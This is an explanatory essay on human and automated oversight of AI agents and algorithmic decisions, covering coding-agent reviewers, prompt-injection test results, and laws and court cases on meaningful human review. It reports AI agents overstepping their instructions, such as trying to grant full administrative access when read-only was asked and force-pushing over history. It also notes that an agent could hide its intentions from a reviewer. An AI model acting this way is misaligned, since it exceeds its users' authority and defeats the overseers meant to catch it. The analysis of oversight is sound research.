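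Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

OpenAI had released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval,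 Codex would have had to ask users about all 720.

Both companies have measured how many dangerous actions their reviewers let through.

| Automated reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | The 1,053 commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
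| Auto-review | Artificial cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial attacks using hidden instructions to run code or send out data | 0.7% |

The two companies used different tests, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. The 17 percent figure deserves the most attention because it comes from real sessions, though it represents only about nine mistakes. Auto mode rarely interfered with safe work, blocking 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

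Outside testing supports part of the case for automated review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any reviewer, so nearly all of Claude's protection came from the models, not the reviewer. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test.

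Anthropic also reports on real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both methods prevented harm equally well.

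### Whether a person's authority still comes first

The best argument for automated reviewers is that they can apply a standing authority, one of the four levels of advance permission. The user sets the task and the limits, and the software checks each action against them. On this view, a user exercises more judgment by setting the limits carefully once than by clicking yes 50 times without reading.

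In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt because it went far beyond the request. The person's instruction limited what the agent could do even though nobody was watching at the time.

Automated review also has to be compared with what users actually did. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. For these users, auto mode adds a check that was missing.

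Many users have not set any rules. Auto mode blocks more than 20 kinds of action by default, and Anthropic notes that people can start using it without writing anything themselves. Users who never change the defaults have accepted somebody else's rules, but they haven't necessarily considered which actions those rules should allow. They could switch the feature off, but leaving it on is closer to not using a veto than to giving consent.

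A more serious objection is that the software also interprets what the user meant. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode had allowed and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. California law does not let human representatives define the scope of their own authority. An automated reviewer that decides what "clean up" permits helps define the scope of the agent's authority, and the user may learn of this only after the history has been overwritten.

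In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) write that people who give an agent a goal delegate discretion, the judgment about how to pursue it, as well as action. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing agents on routine research tasks. An agent asked to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies used a single fly to represent the whole group, and by chance the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, which they called "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

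A reviewer that looks for dangerous commands would probably have found nothing to block there. The agent did nothing forbidden, but it did not do what the scientists wanted. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended.

Passi and Singh oppose having people approve every step, because agents would then lose much of their practical value. They argue that overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, observe enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time. Companies tend to provide a way to intervene, usually a pause button or an approval prompt, but neglect knowledge and observation. Users then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little control over. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier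 to inspect, and the organisations that use them to give overseers enough time, training and authority. An automated reviewer does not remove these duties, because someone still has to check what it has allowed.

Whether human authority comes first depends on how much a rule leaves for the software to interpret. A £100 limit on payments leaves very little. Auto mode has some such limits, including rules that administrators can add to forbid an action even when a user asks for it. But a director who tells the software to allow "reasonable" payments has authorised a reviewer without deciding what it may approve. That may be acceptable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, but not when the software can stop someone's rent money or delete a company's records.

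The makers of these tools partly agree. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice is sensible, but the company's own study suggests many people would approve such changes without noticing the danger.

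An organisation could require approval from both a person and a program for serious actions, so that neither a tired person nor a mistaken program could let one through alone. In Anthropic's test, this would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. People might contribute more if software handled the routine requests and they saw three a day instead of 720, but nobody has yet shown this. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every excessive action to the participants and spared them eight harmless ones, yet they still approved 46 percent of the excessive actions.

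## What the law requires a person to decide

Some laws reserve a decision for a person, so an organisation can't always choose between a tired approver and a program. Other laws apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision, while the EU's AI Act mostly requires that somebody be able to oversee a system and intervene. If the benefits agency wanted its software to stop a tenant's payment overnight and a caseworker to look at the file a week later, only a law that reserves the decision for a person would clearly prevent this.

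### Suspended accounts and refused treatment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or to do equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". The article makes no exception for emergencies. Under this default-block rule, a platform whose software suspects a driver of fraud at 3 a.m. needs someone on duty to suspend the account, and the driver can keep working until that person decides.

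*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas that suggests how often software wrongly deactivates workers. Nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The directive is less clear about what counts as taking a decision. Staff who monitor a platform's automated systems and evaluate their effects must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. But the sentence requiring a human being to decide on suspensions does not mention competence, time or information, so a platform might argue that an employee who clicked through 200 suspensions had taken 200 decisions.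 A suspended worker must at least get written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and can request a review, which the platform has to answer within two weeks. If all 200 workers received identical reasons, that would be some evidence that nobody had thought about their cases.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), citing a count by the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published even a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) adds that unions expect some governments to weaken their existing labour laws. A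 directive binds governments and generally gives a worker no claim against a private company until it is written into national law, so a driver in Berlin can't yet rely on Article 10(5) against a platform.

California has a more demanding rule for health insurers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may decide what is medically necessary, and that person must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. An insurer that refuses care must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

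The law covers authority, judgment and responsibility in a few lines. It also applies to reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials in batches. Signing in batches can hardly count as considering each patient's history, although the law sets no minimum time. The main gap is that state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

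More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in insurance decisions. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven that passed laws in 2026. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force, while those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027 and the one in Illinois a year later. According to RISE Health, all seven share the principle that an algorithm doesn't make the final decision on a denial. But their wording differs, which affects how much a doctor has to do.

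- **Alabama.** AI may not be the sole maker of a coverage decision, as Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) summarises the law. An insurer might argue that one doctor's signature is enough to meet this.
- **Arizona.** A medical director must use "independent medical judgement" before a denial becomes final and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, according to *Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026). The law took effect on 1 July 2026.
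- **Texas.** An automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as the American Medical Association quotes it, though insurers may use software for administrative support and fraud detection. Read strictly, this could stop an insurer from showing its doctors a recommended denial at all.
- **Iowa.** A qualified reviewer or clinical peer has to make the denial, and the insurer's reviewing organisation must attest to the qualifications of that person. The National Law Review notes that the attestation goes to the patient's doctor and not to the patient.

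California's law forbids software to deny care at all. The words "in whole or in part" in that sentence of the law describe how far a denial rests on medical necessity, not how far it rests on AI. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) instead summarizes the law as a ban on AI as the "sole means" of denying care, which would make it similar to Alabama's.

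### Article 22 and the score behind a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers far more decisions but demands less. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

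Those remedies may all come after the decision has taken effect. A lender that relies on the contract exception may refuse a loan by computer today and have an employee review the refusal next month. In the terms used for approvals, this is more like a request for a late veto than like consent.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person for show. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities warned against "fabricating human involvement". Under these guidelines, oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority went into more detail in a 2025 draft on meaningful human intervention. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026)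 also covers that draft.

A company might instead have its software only produce a number and leave the decision to another company's employee. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in a ruling of 7 December 2023. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it worked, but kept secret how much weight it gave to different facts. It also argued that the banks made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

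The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the bank refused almost all applicants with low scores. The judges reasoned that the applicant might otherwise get no explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

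This ruling would matter to a benefits agency that bought risk scores from a contractor. If caseworkers suspended 97 of every 100 payments with a high score, the contractor might legally be making the decision, even if caseworkers entered each suspension. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. The agency would do better to show what its staff consider besides the score, and what they did when they disagreed with it.

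In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may take them. The draft specifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would remove one of the stronger arguments for lenders and insurers to use an employee, because they could no longer lose the contract exception merely by having staff who could do the job.

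### Uber's drivers and the symbolic reviewer

Two legal disputes with Uber show how Article 22 works when a company says people were involved in a decision. In the earlier dispute, drivers from Britain and Portugal lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud, which they denied. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange.

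Uber replied that its software only produced signals. A specialist risk team in Kraków investigated them, and by Uber's account two members of the team had to agree before the company permanently deactivated a driver. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021 and found no solely automated decision.

The Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber had described a procedure, but had not shown what its employees did in these drivers' cases or what qualified them to judge fraud. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before the deactivations, and the drivers received standard messages with hardly any information about what they had allegedly done. The judges concluded that the human contribution was little more than a "purely symbolic act", so Article 22 applied. They ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had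 not fully complied and owed about €584,000 in penalty payments.

The two courts applied the same article to the same team in Kraków. The first accepted a plausible account of the procedure, while the second wanted evidence that someone had judged these particular cases. Under the second approach, a company has to keep records of its reviewers' work, because a log with two names proves only that two people clicked. The driver's account also becomes relevant, as a check that doesn't rely on the software's data.

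The later case had a simpler finding and a far larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, cooperated in the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the ground as the "complete absence of human intervention".

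Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few people were affected, with 126 drivers in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. The small number of drivers may reasonably bear on the size of the fine, but not on whether a person should have reviewed each case. At an hour each, one employee could have reviewed all 126 cases in less than four weeks.

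### Britain and California define involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, organisations may take most significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. If the benefits agency is British, it could therefore have more freedom to let software stop a housing payment than a disability payment.

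The Act defines a solely automated decision, which Article 22 left to guidelines, as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but a minister can define it for particular kinds of case through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. Since the Commons hardly ever refuses, the minister will in practice be fairly free to decide whether a quick check counts.

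California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition. Its regulations apply to businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People can then get an explanation and in many cases opt out, but a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can change the decision.

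The technology does not count as replacing human decisions if a person is involved, and the regulations set out what that person must do:

1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

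A caseworker who sees only a name, a score and a button would fail the second test, even with full authority to refuse. An earlier draft of California's rules would have covered more, including technology that substantially helped a person to decide, but the regulator dropped this before adopting the final version. A careful human review takes a system outside the California rules, whereas under the SCHUFA ruling in Europe, a score may itself be a decision if the bank draws strongly on it, and a bank employee's review does not necessarily change that.

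The table compares the exact words on which each rule depends, including the AI Act's, and gives its status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Words about the person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | The decision "shall be taken by a human being" | Four countries met the deadline of 2 December |
| California insurance law (SB 1120) | A professional decides "by reviewing and considering" the patient's case | In force since January 2025 |
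| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision "based solely on automated processing" | In force since 2018; rewrite proposed in November 2025 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | In force since February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | The person must "review and analyze" the output and have authority to change the decision | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
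| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system "effectively" | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Where these rules or the guidance on them describe a real reviewer, they nearly always mention authority to change the outcome, but they are vaguer about judgment. California's two definitions require the person to examine specific material, while the phrase "taken by a human being" doesn't specify what the person must examine. None of the six sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A caseworker with 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each file could satisfy the wording of most of them, and an agency's lawyers could easily write a procedure that appeared to comply. The Amsterdam appeal judges were better able to assess the human review because they asked what had happened in actual cases.

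### Oversight that has only to be possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the benefits agency's system would qualify if it were in the EU and used AI. The developer must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

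Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles require that a qualified person be able to stop the system, but they do not generally require that person to approve its actions beforehand. Software that suspended 2,000 payments every night could comply if trained caseworkers were able to monitor it, override individual suspensions and switch it off.

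*When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, by the education nonprofit DG Humana (2026), describes an invented case in which a housing office clerk oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and can't see what the ranking left out. She has authority and a means of intervening, but courts will have to decide whether she has the "support" that Article 26 requires. There seems to be a strong case that she doesn't.

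The Act requires human approval before action in only one case, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A single refusal blocks the action. Lawmakers added this requirement because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, who cannot correct the mistake beforehand.

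Requiring two reviewers adds limited protection. In Anthropic's study of coding testers, each person missed about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands. If reviewers of face matches missed errors at the same rate and independently of each other, two of them would still let through about 75 of every 100 false matches. Their mistakes would probably not be independent, since both would compare the same two photographs and know that the software had found a match. EU or national law can also exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where legislators consider it disproportionate, and these are the fields in which a false match does the most harm.

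The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. DG Humana reports that two of the Commission's advisory groups issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026 calling for "meaningful human oversight" and for stronger safeguards where uses of AI are highly autonomous or hard to reverse, since being able to intervene afterwards helps least in those cases.

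### A letter that was not a decision

All these rules depend on someone being able to tell when a decision has been made. An Australian case shows that this can be unclear, and that requiring a human mind may harm the person the requirement was meant to protect.

A taxpayer, Pintarich, owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest on his unpaid tax. In December 2014 he received a letter, sent on the office's behalf, saying that it agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including the interest, if he paid by 30 January 2015. Pintarich paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed the interest because nobody had decided to waive it. An official had entered details into a computer system, which produced the letter from a template, and the official had not looked at the text before it went out.

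Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to release him from the interest and that the office could not go back on it. In May 2018 the Full Federal Court rejected this argument by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act that then expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had reached no conclusion about waiving the interest, so there was no decision for the office to honour.

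Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought it wrong that an agency could send a letter that any reader would take for a decision and then disown it by pointing to what an official had or had not thought. He also warned that the majority's test was outdated, since complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". Later that year, the High Court refused permission for a further appeal.

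The majority's test had a perverse effect in Pintarich's case, though it looks like a strict version of the principle that a person must judge before a system acts. The tax office had chosen the template and the procedure by which letters went out unread, and the test let it rely on its own failure to exercise judgment as a defence. The tenant who is owed £860 would be in the same position if the benefits agency's software sent her a letter promising the money and the agency later replied that nobody had meant it. Air Canada, by contrast, had to pay for what its chatbot had told a customer.

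The law should separate the question of whether an agency must stand by what its system did from the question of whether the agency was entitled to let the system act without a person's judgment. The agency should usually have to stand by the system's action, because people have to be able to rely on official letters. Australian social security law ensures this by treating a computer's decision as a decision of the department's secretary. This makes the department answerable, but it doesn't ensure that a person judged the case, since the secretary has usually never heard of it. A law meant to protect people from unauthorised automation should let them challenge an action because no person judged it, without letting the agency use the same reason to avoid responsibility.

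### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that much of this legislation makes matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that they shared an untested assumption that people can detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The research he reviewed suggested that people defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and that explanations of how it works often fail to help.

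Green's more serious charge is that when a legislature permits a flawed algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, and the person can't do the job, the rule gives the algorithm legitimacy it doesn't deserve. The agency can point to the overseer as its safeguard, and the vendor can say that its product only advises. When something goes wrong, a front-line employee becomes the moral crumple zone and takes the blame. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

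Experiments on approval since 2022 mostly support Green's first point, and the law itself supports the second. Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a court accepts that a human was meaningfully involved, so the people affected lose the article's right to contest it. If the reviewer caught hardly any errors, they may have less protection than if the agency had admitted that its software decided alone.

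The best reply is that these rules not only require a person to catch errors but also give people outside the organisation grounds to challenge its decisions. Uber's drivers could force the company to account for its deactivations only because the law required a human role and the company had to prove that the role was real. The threat of an €825 million fine also changes how companies build their systems, even if individual reviewers remain mediocre. If a legislature repealed the rules because people review badly, the algorithms would stay in place without this legal pressure on the companies that use them.

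The reply is weaker for the majority of people, who never get to court. A claimant who doesn't know that software flagged her can't argue that the human review was only a formality. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, therefore tries to repair oversight rather than abandon it. In a 2023 article on the AI Act, he proposes treating human overseers with the same institutional distrust that democracies apply to officials, for example by limiting their terms, having several people decide together and requiring them to give reasons that a court can examine.

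Green's alternative is also closer to the principle of prior authority than his criticism makes it appear. When a public body approves an algorithm before an agency may use it, it gives a standing authority. That suits cases that are alike, but it can't take account of one tenant's stay in hospital. Where such facts matter, someone still has to look at the case before the payment stops, and Green's demand for evidence should then extend to what that caseworker sees on screen and how many cases they handle.

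## Conditions that must hold in a real deployment

A caseworker's approval involves judgment only under certain working conditions, most of which her employer controls. Several publications list these conditions. The Executable Company's *Responsibility Before Automation*, an essay in a business newsletter, names evidence, competence, time, authority and a real right to refuse. CIEHF's *Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022), a guide from Britain's professional body for ergonomics, advises organisations to state where authority, responsibility and control lie for each automated task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) pairs each condition with something an auditor can measure, and the table below takes a similar approach.

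| Condition | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Which facts did the approver see that the software had neither supplied nor selected? |
| Time | How many minutes does a competent person need for a case, and how many did the approver have? |
| A manageable number of cases | On the busiest day, did the work fit into the hours available? |
| Practised competence | How many planted errors did approvers find last quarter without the software's help? |
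| Power to refuse without penalty | What happened to the last 20 people who refused, and to the actions they refused? |
| A safe state while waiting | If nobody answered for two days, what would happen to each pending action? |
| Liability that follows authority | Who set the rule behind a harmful action, and who paid for the harm? |

A deployment must meet all seven conditions. For example, an experienced caseworker with plenty of time will still approve a wrongful suspension if the case file is false.

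### Evidence from outside the machine

Suppose the benefits software finds two income records for one recipient that differ by £400 a month, and shows the caseworker a summary. The second record may belong to someone else with the same name. Nothing in the file will reveal this, because the software compiled it assuming that both records belong to one person. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the system has already ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default by the time a person clicks approve.

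Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that reading a system's own record more carefully may not reveal whether it has drifted from the goal set by a person or institution entitled to set it. The record consists of every input, output and log the system can read. Suppose two runs leave exactly the same record, but only one served the goal. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not fix this.

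In their example, someone tells an AI coding agent to update a service, which the agent reaches through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service, the agent's log looks the same as it would after a correct update. Only outside information, such as an authenticated identity for the service, can distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues call the point where such information or judgment enters a system an anchor. For the recipient with two income records, the anchor could be a phone call to her or her employer.

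The proof is short and sound, but it applies only where two such runs are possible, and someone has to establish that for each deployment. It does not apply to software that only adds up a column of payments, because the software's record contains everything needed to check the sum. Where outside information is needed, it need not come from a person, since an automatic query to the employer's payroll might settle the question just as well. The paper's larger claim, that human judgment cannot be eliminated, depends on a premise of human authority that the mathematics does not prove. Li and colleagues consider only systems that serve human purposes, and they define the goal as whatever the authorised person or institution has stipulated.

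An auditor can test this condition by taking 50 approved suspensions and tracing the source of each fact the caseworker saw. If every fact came through the software, the caseworker could check only that the file was internally consistent.

### How far apart the checks can be

An AI agent that handles a long case also needs checks along the way. Li and colleagues propose a rule for spacing them. Let *p* be a lower limit on the probability that the agent gets a step right, given that it got all the earlier steps right. Let *τ* (tau) be the required probability that everything since the last check is right, chosen according to how much risk the task can bear. The probability that *L* steps in a row are right is at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times. The largest number of steps that still meets the target is

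L\* = floor(ln *τ* / ln *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number.

With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, the rule allows 13 steps between checks, but that target accepts almost an even chance that something has gone wrong before each check. Raising *τ* to 0.9 reduces the limit to 2 steps. With *p* = 0.99, the same two targets allow 68 and 10 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran at most ten steps before intervention. A ten-step run would meet the stricter target only if each step were right about 99 percent of the time.

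The rule depends on several assumptions.

- The agent starts each stretch with everything correct.
- The value of *p* holds in all the situations the agent will meet. The steps need not be independent of each other.
- Someone has defined what counts as a step and what counts as getting it right, including any consequences that nobody can undo.
- If every step is right, the whole task is right.

None of these conditions is easy to confirm for a benefits case. An agency might measure *p* on straightforward claims and then find it much lower for seasonal workers. The formula also treats every step alike, so Li and colleagues separately call for a check before any serious irreversible action.

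The quality of the checker does not affect L\*, but it does affect the final result. For a task of 100 steps with a check after every 13, Li and colleagues calculate a risk of at most 3.8 percent that at least one check leaves an error behind. They assume that each check corrects 99 percent of the errors that reach it and never spoils correct work. If each check corrected only 80 percent, the same formula would give an upper limit of 56 percent. The actual risk could be lower, but most people in the approval experiments did far worse than 80 percent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people also spoil correct work, and cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

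### Time and the number of cases

According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the human reviewers' total time. When reviewers have too little time, they become more lenient as well as less accurate. The paper cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

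The earlier estimates for the benefits office assumed that each caseworker had eight hours a day of uninterrupted review. If breaks, letters and phone calls take two of those hours, ten caseworkers have 3,600 minutes a day, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 2,000 flags. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can review 300 flags a day. Reviewing all 2,000 would take 400 hours, which would require 67 caseworkers at six hours each.

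Suppose 5 percent of the flags, or 100 a day, are wrong, and reviewers catch 10 percent of the wrong flags they check hastily and 80 percent of those they check carefully. These rates are illustrative, and a real agency would have to measure its own. The table compares three ways to use the same ten people, assuming that they never reject a correct flag.

| Use of the day | Wrong flags caught | Wrongful suspensions if unreviewed payments stop anyway | Wrongful suspensions if unreviewed payments continue |
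|---|---|---|---|
| A hasty look at all 2,000 | 10 of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| A careful look at 300 random cases, 15 of them wrong | 12 of 15 | 88 | 3 |
| A careful look at 300 well-chosen cases, 60 of them wrong | 48 of 60 | 52 | 12 |

Carefully reviewing a random 15 percent of the cases catches slightly more errors than hastily reviewing all of them, and carefully reviewing well-chosen cases catches almost five times as many. But what happens to the other 1,700 payments matters more than how the agency picks the 300. If the agency stops those payments without review, at least 52 households wrongly lose money each day, even with the best selection. If the payments continue, the number falls to 12 or fewer.

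Which flags caseworkers should review also depends on what happens to the cases they don't review. If those payments stop anyway, caseworkers should review the most doubtful flags, because those are the households they can protect from wrongful suspension. If unreviewed payments continue, reviewing the most doubtful flags produces more wrongful suspensions and fewer justified ones (240 instead of 285) than reviewing flags at random, so the agency should start with its strongest flags.

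Under the principle of prior authority, the 1,700 payments must continue until someone entitled to decide has judged the cases, individually or as a class. The cases can't all wait in a queue that grows by 1,700 a day. The agency can make the software flag fewer cases, hire more people, let weak flags lapse, or give standing authority for a class of nearly identical cases.

Standing authority to act without reviewing each case requires its own evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies a useful rule of thumb: to show that the error rate is below some level, an organisation should check about three divided by that level cases and find no errors. If the director would accept one wrongful suspension in 1,000 among people listed as dead, her staff would have to check about 3,000 such cases without finding a mistake, which would take the whole office ten days.

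The agency also can't use a review of a sample to claim that people reviewed all 2,000 cases. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring manager who studies the candidates that software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ICO's draft guidance applies the test for meaningful involvement to each decision, not to the process as a whole. The final version was still forthcoming on 13 November 2026, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

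Choosing which cases people should review is also difficult. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems of almost equal accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work but only 29.6 percent of the second's, presumably because the second system's errors were easier to locate. If the benefits software sends caseworkers only the cases it is least confident about, they will not see the errors it is confident about. The office could therefore reserve 50 of its 300 daily reviews for random cases. In a month of 20 working days, that would give it 1,000 cases to estimate how often the flags are wrong.

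### Competence kept up by practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains how automation can leave the people who supervise it less able to take over. Designers who thought operators unreliable automated what they could and left operators the rest, including taking over when something went wrong. Emergencies demand more skill than usual, but an operator who has only watched a process for months is out of practice, having lost the fine timing that manual control needs, and has no current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no such chance.

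Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later operators would lack those skills. Operators of the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might therefore need the most training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or practise on a simulator.

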